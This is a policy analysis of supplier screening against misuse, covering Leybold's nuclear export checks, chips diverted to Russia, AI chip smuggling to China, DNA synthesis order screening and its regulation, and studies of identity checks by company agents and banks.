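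Goods could also leak through an ordinary domestic sale. A Munich company bought pumps and other enrichment equipment between 1999 and 2004 and shipped it illegally to Pakistan, and a court sentenced its owner to more than seven years in prison, Dawn reported. The equipment was worth only about €400,000. Leybold's promise to check German buyers as well as foreign ones was aimed at such sales. A company also cannot control what employees do after they leave. DW's *Germans Allegedly Involved in Pakistan Nuclear Scandal* relays a report that investigators suspected two former Leybold employees of illicit dealings with Khan.

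By 2017 Leybold knew that buyers in sensitive regions were seeking its pumps and spare parts through third parties in many countries. It therefore asked resellers for a declaration filled in by the end user and offered them "full project protection" in return (Leybold 2017), which presumably meant that it would not use the end user's name to bypass the reseller and sell to the customer directly. Resellers have a commercial reason to hide their customers even when everyone is honest, which makes it harder to notice resellers who hide them for other reasons.

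### Few competitors followed

Wirtz and his American colleague said that another company would always fill the orders they refused. They had an interest in making their employer look exceptional, but other evidence supports them. In *Global Trade Control* (2011), a presentation to European security officials nineteen years after the charter, Wirtz was still calling for "voluntary self-restraint" by key industries. He also showed why the law alone did not work. Some of the parts he pictured were on the control lists while similar ones were not, and the rules that cover unlisted goods for suspicious uses do little when the buyer keeps the use secret.

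In 2011 the British government tried to spread the practice by funding Project Alpha, a team at King's College London that advised exporters on avoiding illicit trade. Within two years the team had worked with more than 300 companies and trade bodies, its researcher Daniel Salisbury reported in the Arms Control Association's *How the Private Sector Can Do More to Prevent Illicit Trade*. Companies could become "Partners Against Proliferation" by promising to do more than the law required, to make sure their business partners did the same, and to share suspicious enquiries with the team.

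Salisbury gave two reasons why obeying the law was insufficient. First, weapons programmes also want goods that no government controls, such as the industrial control systems found in most large factories. All the nuclear cases that a UN panel on Iran investigated for its 2013 report involved at least some unlisted items. Second, a government may license a sale to a front company that it knows nothing about. Lists of banned buyers help little, because a banned company usually changes its name first. An American indictment of one Chinese supplier to Iran listed 13 company names and eight personal aliases.

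He also thought that a manufacturer's extra checks would bring little benefit if its distributors made none. He proposed working through the big aerospace and defence companies, which buy from the small specialist firms that smugglers target and could require them to make proper checks as a condition of business. That would give a small firm a commercial reason to refuse suspicious orders, which Leybold's example alone did not. Even ordinary compliance is costly for small firms. In a 2009 British government survey of more than 500 exporters, 82% said it cost them between 1% and 10% of revenue, and 12% said it cost more.

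Project Alpha had some influence on governments. Britain submitted the project's partnership guidelines to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to IDSA, an Indian defence think tank. But the team depended on a few people and on outside money, and it closed in early 2020 when one of its leaders moved to another institute, according to *Project Alpha* (2022). Hobbs and Young, two of the team's colleagues at King's College, had argued in *Calling All Actors* (2015) that industry would need punishments and incentives as well as new norms.

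It has probably become easier since the 1990s for a refused buyer to find another supplier. In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) expected the most troublesome future suppliers to appear in countries with growing industries and weak export controls, and singled out China. If a Chinese company can make an adequate pump, a refusal by a company in Cologne does less to stop a buyer than it did when Soreq could find no other supplier.

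### Western chips in Russian weapons

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell Russia a wide range of technology, including chips, and said it would refuse most applications. Intel, AMD and other American chipmakers soon stopped all sales to Russia. This initially went further than the law required, since the simplest chips were not on the department's control list and could still legally be sold to civilian customers.

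Western chips kept reaching Russia. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), the Kyiv School of Economics examined nearly 2,800 foreign components that Ukraine had found in Russian weapons. About 95% came from companies based in countries that had imposed sanctions, and 72% from American companies. Some of these components may have been made years before the invasion, so the figures measure Russia's dependence on Western chips better than they measure how many got past export controls.

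Trade figures are a better guide to leakage. KSE estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", the chips and other items that matter most to its weapons. That was only about 10% less than before the sanctions. More than 40% came from companies based in sanctioning countries, though most of the goods reached Russia through sellers in places such as China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

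These figures imply that the restrictions denied Russia only roughly a tenth of these goods by value. Russia had been importing about $9.7 billion of them in a comparable period. If Western companies had made all of them, about 40% of the old demand leaked through (*l* = 0.4) and substitutes met about 84% of the rest (*s* = 0.84). Western companies had not made all of them, so the true leakage is higher and the substitution lower, but the denied share is the same.

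Russia's imports fell more in quantity than in spending, because it paid higher prices. If prices rose by 25%, a 10% fall in spending means Russia received 28% fewer goods (0.9 ÷ 1.25 = 0.72). The customs categories also include civilian goods, and the army presumably got first choice of what arrived. So the restrictions raised Russia's costs and may have hurt its civilian industry more than its weapons factories.

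A September 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, four American companies whose chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. The companies had stopped their own sales to Russia but relied heavily on distributors to control where the chips went next. The report criticised them for auditing those distributors too rarely and for missing warning signs that chips were being diverted.

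Screening customers is harder for chipmakers than it was for Leybold. A chip may pass from the manufacturer to an authorised distributor, then to a smaller dealer, then to a trading company in Hong Kong before it reaches Russia. The manufacturer usually knows the distributor and perhaps the distributor's customer. Many of the chips cost a few dollars, and few buyers would answer 26 questions to get them. But the companies could have done more with the information they already had. A distributor's sales records will show when a new trading company orders large numbers of parts used in missiles, much as the vacuum manufacturer's central office could see the Pakistani enquiries.

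### AI chips smuggled to China

Advanced AI chips should be easier to control, since they cost tens of thousands of dollars each and buyers order them in large batches. American law has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, so sellers must often refuse Chinese buyers. The voluntary part is how closely a seller checks a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia who gives no obvious cause for suspicion.

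In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At roughly $25,000 a chip, the median would be worth about $3.5 billion. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods, so the researchers relied on press reports and other indirect evidence. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a large training cluster.

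Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. That December, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, partly to China, between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors said others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. At $25,000 each, $160 million would buy about 6,400 chips, less than 5% of the CNAS median estimate for a single year.

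A larger case followed in March 2026. Prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, though not the company itself, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and the defendants had arranged for dummy servers to replace the missing ones during inspections. If the allegations are true, even visiting the buyer's premises was not a reliable check. The allegations also suggest that a seller's staff can have reasons not to screen customers carefully, since their pay may depend on sales.

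In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China reported that China uses sophisticated smuggling networks but also buys large volumes of advanced AI chips legally (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). If the US government lets many chips through, a seller that investigates its Malaysian customers more closely than the law requires may do little to keep chips from China.

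The committee recommended four bills. One would require licences for advanced chips destined for "countries of concern", one would tie exports to China's own production capacity, and one would seek matching restrictions from allies. These three would do little about chips whose export papers list Malaysia as the destination. The fourth was the Remote Access Security Act, the House's bill on rented chips. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes a separate proposal to make cloud companies check who rents their chips.

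### Making the seller answer for the next buyer

Governments have begun to ask exporters to look beyond the first buyer. SECO, the Swiss government's economic affairs office, tells exporters that until recently it was largely enough to know their own customer. It now recommends ongoing checks on end users because the risk of diversion has grown.

The European Union has made some of this compulsory. Its "no re-export to Russia" clause, part of the December 2023 sanctions package, has applied since 20 March 2024. When an EU company sells certain sensitive goods, including those that matter most on the battlefield, to a buyer outside the EU, the contract must forbid re-export to Russia or for use there. The contract must also provide adequate remedies for a breach, such as a financial penalty or the right to cancel, and the exporter must report any breach it learns of to its national authority.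 Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt.

A contract binds only the people who sign it. If a dealer in Dubai sells to a second dealer, who sells to Russia, the exporter can pursue the first dealer but not the second, unless the first passed the clause along. The exporter also has to discover the breach and then sue in a country that may not enforce EU sanctions. The clause probably works better on established distributors, who risk losing a business relationship, than on newly formed trading companies.

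Since December 2024, EU exporters of the battlefield items have also had to assess the risk that their goods will reach Russia, take steps to reduce it, and make sure that the foreign subsidiaries they control do the same. This is close to what Leybold chose to do in 1992. But the EU adopted the requirement after trade data showed large volumes of goods moving through third countries, and there is little sign that Leybold's example influenced it. A scandal also led to the law in Leybold's case.

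The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported, and would require sellers to report signs of diversion. One method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip that replies that quickly to a computer in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also cause one.

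A location check would let the seller track its goods after resale, which neither Leybold nor Texas Instruments could do. It suits a server that stays online in a data centre, but not a vacuum pump or a two-dollar chip inside a drone, which cannot respond to a message. In late 2025 Nvidia developed optional location software for its customers, but a customer who intends to send the chips to China is unlikely to install it, so the check would have to be compulsory to catch smugglers.

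Compulsory tracking could also drive away honest buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, which it could then legally sell in China, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Chinese companies worried about tracking or back doors have a reason to buy from Huawei instead, but those already paying smugglers for Nvidia's chips evidently thought they were better than Huawei's.

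## DNA synthesis companies that screen orders

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem much like Leybold's. Nearly all their customers are honest biologists, but a few orders could help somebody build a virus. The companies agreed on a way to screen orders before any government had published guidance, and governments have since adopted much of it. The screening is meant mostly to stop lone terrorists and small groups, since a state with a weapons programme could presumably make its own DNA. Customers' nationality matters much less than what they order and whether they have a good reason to want it.

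### What the sellers feared

A DNA synthesis company receives a genetic sequence as text and sends back the physical molecule. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made live poliovirus from DNA ordered this way, without starting from the virus itself. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, meant the work as a warning that terrorists could do the same (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

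The sellers also worried about breaking the law. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without government permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law covered any virus that shared more than 85% of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the harmless relative that doctors use as the smallpox vaccine. A company that filled a routine order for vaccine research could therefore fear that it was helping to commit a felony.

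Two press investigations then brought the industry bad publicity. In November 2005, New Scientist questioned 16 firms and found that some made almost no checks on the order or the customer (*Your bioweapon is in the mail*, 2005). The following June, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to have a piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (Morton, 2006) reported that the seller, VH Bio of Gateshead, had not screened the sequence. The story made the front page, although the piece was only 78 letters long, about 0.04% of the genome and nowhere near a complete virus. Scientists had advised the reporter on how to keep the hazard as small as possible.

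That summer seven companies, including the American firms Blue Heron and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), formed a consortium to make their checks consistent. They also wanted to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened, and to avoid more laws like the smallpox one. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

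### The two checks

By 2009 the industry was arguing over how thorough the checks should be. A group of German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would examine any order that resembled something dangerous. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed automatically comparing orders with a fixed list, which would be faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Critics said many firms already screened more thoroughly, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. In November they founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with Blue Heron, GenScript and IDT, and its protocol was very similar to the stricter and more expensive German code.

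Members first check the sequence of every gene order, comparing all of it with a database of regulated pathogens and at least one large public database. They also translate the DNA into the proteins it would produce and compare those. When the software finds a match to a pathogen or toxin, a human expert accepts the order, accepts it after asking the customer further questions, or rejects it.

The second check is on the customer. Every customer must give an institution, a shipping address, a country, a phone number and an email address, and the company compares the name with government lists of banned parties. If the order contains a regulated sequence, the company also verifies the customer independently and asks what the sequence is for. Screening relies heavily on this second check because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order pathogen genes, so a company learns little about the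 buyer from a match alone. Members keep their screening records for eight years.

The consortium has since tightened the protocol. The 2017 version limited the supply of regulated sequences to genuine laboratories in government, universities, non-profit institutes and industry. The 2024 version also forbids members from selling DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller that does not identify the end user. Leybold similarly asked its resellers for end-user declarations.

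### Four fifths of the market

When the IGSC began, its five founders produced 80% of all synthesised genes, according to the trade magazine GEN. The figure seems to have come from the companies, and it covered only gene-length DNA, which was a small part of the market because most sellers then supplied much shorter strands. People still cite 80% for the whole consortium, although it had 23 members by 2022, so the figure is probably more an old estimate than a measurement.

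Membership is also weaker evidence of good screening than it sounds. A company must show that it can screen in order to join, but nobody tests it again afterwards, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes. (EBRC is the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American research group.)

Those outside are mostly smaller companies, whose screening was still inconsistent in 2024, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). In 2025, staff at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions, according to its strategy *How to secure the DNA supply chain*. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on the premises, so no outside seller sees the order.

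China has no national screening policy, but two of its major providers, BGI and Tsingke, take part in the IGSC. In AI, by contrast, American companies aim their rules at Chinese firms. A Chinese DNA company can apply the IGSC protocol without accepting that its own country is the threat.

Even if the consortium holds 80% of the market, it doesn't deny dangerous sequences to 80% of the people who want them for harm, because a refused buyer can go to a company outside it. Almost any seller would serve that buyer equally well. In terms of the denied share, *s* depends on whether the buyer can find a careless seller, whatever its size.

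This is why Monrad and colleagues (2026) count companies instead of sales in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity research, and want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want governments and companies to avoid disclosing which providers are lax. If the 90% applied to the companies that screen, about 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). A buyer who chose a company at random would then succeed about 28% of the time. Those odds might deter many people, since a failed attempt could bring a visit from the FBI, but they would be poor protection against someone who did not mind getting caught.

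### Testing the checks

The Guardian's purchase caught a company that did not screen. Later tests asked the harder question of whether screening works where companies do it.

Esvelt (2024), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a Senate committee about the best-known test of DNA order screening. With the FBI's approval, his team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people, from 38 companies. The buyer gave a false name and employer and did not work on influenza. Thirty-six of the companies shipped the fragments.

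Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC, and at least ten of those shipped, since only two companies overall did not. The team had disguised the orders, so the result measures how well the checks work against deception rather than how often they catch a plain request, which the guidance of the time should have led companies to flag.

The IGSC called the study misleading. It said the sellers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had carried out both checks correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the false employer described in Esvelt's testimony, unless some sellers recognised the MIT laboratories behind the orders anyway. If they did, the consortium's defence is fair as far as the institution is concerned, but those sellers would also have let MIT's reputation reassure them about a person who did not work on influenza.

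A third test covered only the software. Scientists at Microsoft used open-source AI protein design tools to generate thousands of altered versions of a toxin, and found that most of them might get past the screening programs that DNA companies use. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes this as a computer simulation, and nobody made the proteins. The team, which included people from IDT, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience and several suppliers of screening software, published the results in Science in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

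The suppliers then updated their programs, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news service. Nobody knows how many of the designs would work as toxins, so the 3% that escaped might include none that would. But the test used the design tools available at the time, and the programs will need further updates as those tools improve. More encouragingly, competing software suppliers worked together to fix a shared weakness. American AI companies have found it harder to cooperate against distillation, partly because their lawyers worry about antitrust law.

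There is less evidence on the customer check. Epstein and colleagues cite researchers who interviewed 18 companies and found that providers treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had cleared it, but differed widely in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. The researchers attributed these differences to the lack of standard oversight.

### Who pays for checking

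A voluntary restriction usually costs a company the sales it refuses. DNA synthesis companies that screen orders refuse very few, so their cost comes from checking the rest, mainly from paying experts to review matches and question customers. The price of DNA has fallen steadily while the cost of experts' time has not, so screening takes a growing share of each sale.

Suppose screening costs an average of $5 an order (the figures are invented). That is 1% of the price of a $500 gene, but 10% once the same gene sells for $50. A company that skips the checks can then charge $45 and earn the same. Ordinary laboratories that want cheaper DNA lose nothing by switching to it, so the company that screens for dishonest customers loses honest ones.

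Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, point out that some customers prefer sellers that deliver quickly and ask few questions. They add that nobody can verify whether a company screens as well as it claims. A buyer who wanted to reward careful sellers would have trouble identifying them.

Two free tools have reduced the cost of screening. MIT's Media Lab launched a fully automated system in 2019, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity body founded in 2024, offers open-source software. Neither replaces human follow-up with customers, which is the expensive part.

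Companies keep screening despite this because they fear what would happen if something went wrong, which is roughly the reason Hund and Seward found among exporters of nuclear dual-use goods. Epstein and colleagues write that every company in the industry knows what a disaster traced to synthetic DNA would do to its future sales. But a disaster caused by one careless company would hurt the whole industry, so the careful companies have a strong reason to want a law that binds the others. Twist and another American company, Ginkgo, have endorsed bills to require screening.

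### From guidance to a condition of funding

In December 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended most of what US policy now contains. It called for mandatory common standards for screening sequences and vetting customers, and for government grant money to be spent only with sellers that met them. A government working group that began in 2007 chose voluntary guidance instead, because officials could update it as the science changed and would not need to set up a regulator.

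The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft guidance on 27 November 2009, eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol. The consortium said the following January that the two documents were largely consistent. It has since described the protocol as a response to the government's guidance, although the protocol came first. HHS and the IGSC probably did not copy each other, since government and industry had been discussing the same ideas for three years.

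The final guidance of October 2010 was the first from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review. It asked sellers of double-stranded DNA to verify customers, look for warning signs and compare orders with the government's existing lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. Some people in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already adopted. Commenters had asked for a broader list, but HHS said nobody could yet compile one objectively. A National Academies study that year had found that nobody could predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous.

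The guidance then did not change for thirteen years. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that companies widely complied, and again suggested tying research funds to compliance. In 2018 Canadian scientists published a way to build horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. That prompted a review of the guidance, which lapsed and restarted in 2020. The revised guidance of October 2023 covered RNA as well as DNA, much shorter orders, resellers, and makers of benchtop machines. It also went beyond the official lists to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

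The same month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. The White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Under the final version, released that September, federally funded researchers could buy only from sellers that declared they met the framework's requirements. Nobody would verify the declarations at first. Biden's order had also asked NIST, the federal standards agency, to write technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to design tests, but neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

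The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to produce a plan by November to cover research that receives no federal money. They missed both deadlines. Meanwhile, Epstein and colleagues found that some American researchers no longer knew which rules applied to them.

### The November 2026 policy

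The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes a much stricter system than the previous one. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from suppliers on an official list. To be listed, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) through a screener that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised.

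NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research administrators, emphasises the move away from relying on suppliers' own declarations.

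Under the policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The Harvard biologist George Church proposed a similar system in 2004, with a clearinghouse that would also look for related orders at other companies. Without shared reports, each company judges its own orders alone. Pakistan's buyers exploited the same weakness when they spread their enquiries over a manufacturer's sales offices.

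The policy's main limitation is that it binds only researchers with federal grants, who are already subject to their institutions' oversight and are unlikely to be planning an attack. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A malicious buyer with private money is screened only if the seller applies the same checks to everybody. Many suppliers may do so, since running two systems is inconvenient, but NTI notes that nothing requires it, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

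Experts quoted by *Science* gave the policy a qualified welcome, as reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, though he found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it covers only newly sold benchtop synthesisers, not the many already in laboratories. She had welcomed the voluntary guidance of 2010 and argued then against anything stricter.

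### What is binding today

American sellers do not yet have a general legal duty to screen orders, but older laws make it risky not to. Anyone who possesses the complete genomes of certain viruses or the genes for certain toxins needs government authorisation, and exporters need licences for some pathogen sequences. A company that ships one of these to someone not allowed to receive it can be liable whether or not it screened the order.

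| Where | Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federally funded buyers | Must buy from listed suppliers | Issued, phasing in until October 2027 |
| United States, all sellers | Must screen orders and customers | Bills before Congress |
| California State University | Must have guidance on buying from sellers with safeguards | In force since 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for sellers and buyers | Voluntary, since October 2024 |
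| European Union | Biotech Act, with a duty to screen | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, with a duty to screen | Stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |

The British guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023 but has no funding condition. Under it, sellers should verify every customer and ask for updated details every 18 months. The EU proposal is the strongest of these measures. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the Union, regardless of the buyer, and national authorities would audit sellers according to risk. Penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue.

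The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in 2023, was the first bill in Congress to propose mandatory standards, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. The leading bill now is S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would require every company that sells to American customers to screen its orders, and would check compliance with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

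An American screening law would also affect foreign companies. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Any foreign company that wanted to sell to those customers would have to comply, so Mehta and Hopkins think a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. A company in a country without rules could still sell to customers outside the US.

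### Did the protocol speed up the law or delay it?

The protocol clearly influenced government policy. The 2023 guidance adopted its term "bona fide" for legitimate customers, and the 2026 policy has the same eight-year rule for records as the 2009 protocol. HHS may have chosen eight years independently, though, since in 2010 it justified the period by the time limit for prosecuting a related crime. California's 2022 law is the clearest case, because it tells the state's universities to consider adopting the IGSC's criteria when they choose suppliers.

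At first glance, voluntary screening seems to have delayed a government requirement. The advisory board recommended in 2006 that federal funds be tied to screening, but the government first tried to do this in 2024. In the intervening years, officials could see that the largest companies were already screening, and the 2015 finding of widespread compliance made a requirement seem less urgent. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory of self-regulation predicts such a delay, and the companies that organised in 2006 had said they wanted to avoid badly designed laws.

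But the government had other reasons to wait. HHS could not define a dangerous sequence beyond its own lists, and many scientists doubted that a novice could build a virus from mail-order DNA. Nobody had used synthetic DNA in an attack. Beal and Alexanian add that regulators have hesitated to enforce screening without an agreed standard, for fear of stifling innovation or letting big companies write the rules. The comparison with other countries is also evidence against the protocol having delayed a law for long. China and India have large markets and no screening policy, and none of the foreign measures that Mehta and Hopkins list is yet a general screening requirement in force. If the protocol had been holding back a law, one might expect a government that relied on it less to have acted sooner.

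Concern about AI seems to have done more than anything else to prompt federal action on screening. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions between 2006 and 2018 and eighteen in the four years from 2022, though their list includes letters, reports and bills that never became law. The first screening requirement tied to federal funding came from an executive order on AI. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in such a rule because, if a model helps someone design a pathogen, a DNA seller may be the next company able to stop them, and the AI companies would not pay for the screening.

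So the protocol probably delayed a screening requirement by some years during the 2010s and then made it easier to write. By the time the government wanted rules, companies had long experience of screening, working software and a willingness to accept regulation. But neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had passed by mid-November, even though some of the companies they would regulate had asked for the rules.

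## Identity checks by banks, company agents and cloud providers

Some DNA makers and AI developers want governments to make customer checks compulsory. Banks have had to check their customers for decades, so their experience shows what compulsory checks can achieve. The main American statute, the Bank Secrecy Act, dates from 1970. In 1989 the leading industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), and nearly every country has since adopted laws based on its standards against money laundering (hiding where criminal money came from).

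### What a bank has to do

Suppose a trading company in Singapore asks an American bank for an account. The bank first collects and checks the company's name, address and registration number. It then looks for the beneficial owners, the people who really own or control the company. American banks must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a business customer, plus one person who runs it. If a Dubai company owns the Singapore one, the bank has to find the people who own the Dubai company.

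Next the bank judges how risky the customer is. A corner shop needs little scrutiny, while a company that moves money between countries and has no visible business needs a lot. Once the account is open, the bank checks whether the payments fit what the customer said it would do. It reports cash transactions above $10,000, and anything suspicious, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

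A photo ID check like Anthropic's covers only the identification. Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns by monitoring accounts that were already open.

Criminals can conceal their ownership by using a shell company, which has no real business but can hold a bank account. If nobody recorded who was behind the company when it was set up, the police may never find out. FATF's standards therefore also cover the agents who set up companies for clients.

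### Emails to 3,773 company agents

In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether company agents follow the rules. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company for reasons of tax, liability and confidentiality, and asked about the price. Nearly all also asked which identity documents the firm would need. To comply fully, a firm had to ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

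The researchers varied who the emails seemed to come from. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Guinea or Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In another version, the consultant offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random, so any systematic difference in the answers came from the emails, not the firms.

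Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for no documents at all. About a quarter declined the business, and only about a quarter asked for certified ID.

The 22% is an average across American and international samples. Nearly half the firms were American, and 41.5% of the American replies included no request for documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. The table shows how firms in the international sample treated different customers.

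| Customer | Emails | No reply | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Asked for certified ID, among replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |
| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 28% |

Findley and colleagues emphasise that firms asked the corruption-risk customer for certified ID less often than the low-risk one, but this is almost entirely because fewer firms answered him. Among firms that did answer, the rates were 33% and 34%, a difference easily explained by chance. So some firms avoided the risky customer, and the rest treated him like anyone else, which is still a failure because the rules call for closer checks on such people.

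The evidence that customers can get an anonymous company by offering more money is weaker than the researchers suggest. Firms asked for certified ID less often when the customer offered extra, but they also offered a company without any ID less often. Some replies were still alarming. One firm told a customer with the terrorism profile that it could set up the company anonymously for another $25.

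The researchers never bought a company in this study, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Silence was rarely a way of refusing, though, since over 90% of the firms that had never replied also ignored a harmless enquiry.

### Tax havens did better than rich countries

The team calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers to set up a company without ID. It equals one divided by the share of emails that produce such an offer. The count was 7.8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. Firms in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never made such an offer. In the separate American sample, only 10 of the 1,722 firms asked for certified ID.

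*Anonymous shell companies*, a later journal version by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in rich countries complied significantly less than those in developing ones. Cost can hardly be the reason, since firms in poorer countries did better. The researchers attribute better compliance to licensing and audits. Several countries that regulate company agents had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license them. Rich governments had also put more pressure on the havens to reform than on their own firms.

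Stricter ID checks in tax havens did little to stop a determined customer, who could write to a firm in Delaware instead. If firms answer independently, thirty emails to tax havens have about a 70% chance of producing at least one offer without ID, compared with 98% for thirty emails to rich countries. Anthropic's ownership rule has the same weakness when a refused customer can buy from another American developer.

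### Ten years later

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails, after many countries had tightened their laws on beneficial owners. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers without any ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The second list of firms was different, so the apparent decline in ID checks may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

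In the first round, agents tended to comply better in countries with stricter laws, and the strictness of the law accounted for about 17% of the variation in compliance between countries.

Banks did not do much better than company agents. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real shell companies and used them to ask the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked innocent. The banks treated risky and safe companies almost alike. The amount of money the customer offered to bring also made little difference, which would be surprising if greed explained the banks' laxity. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines.

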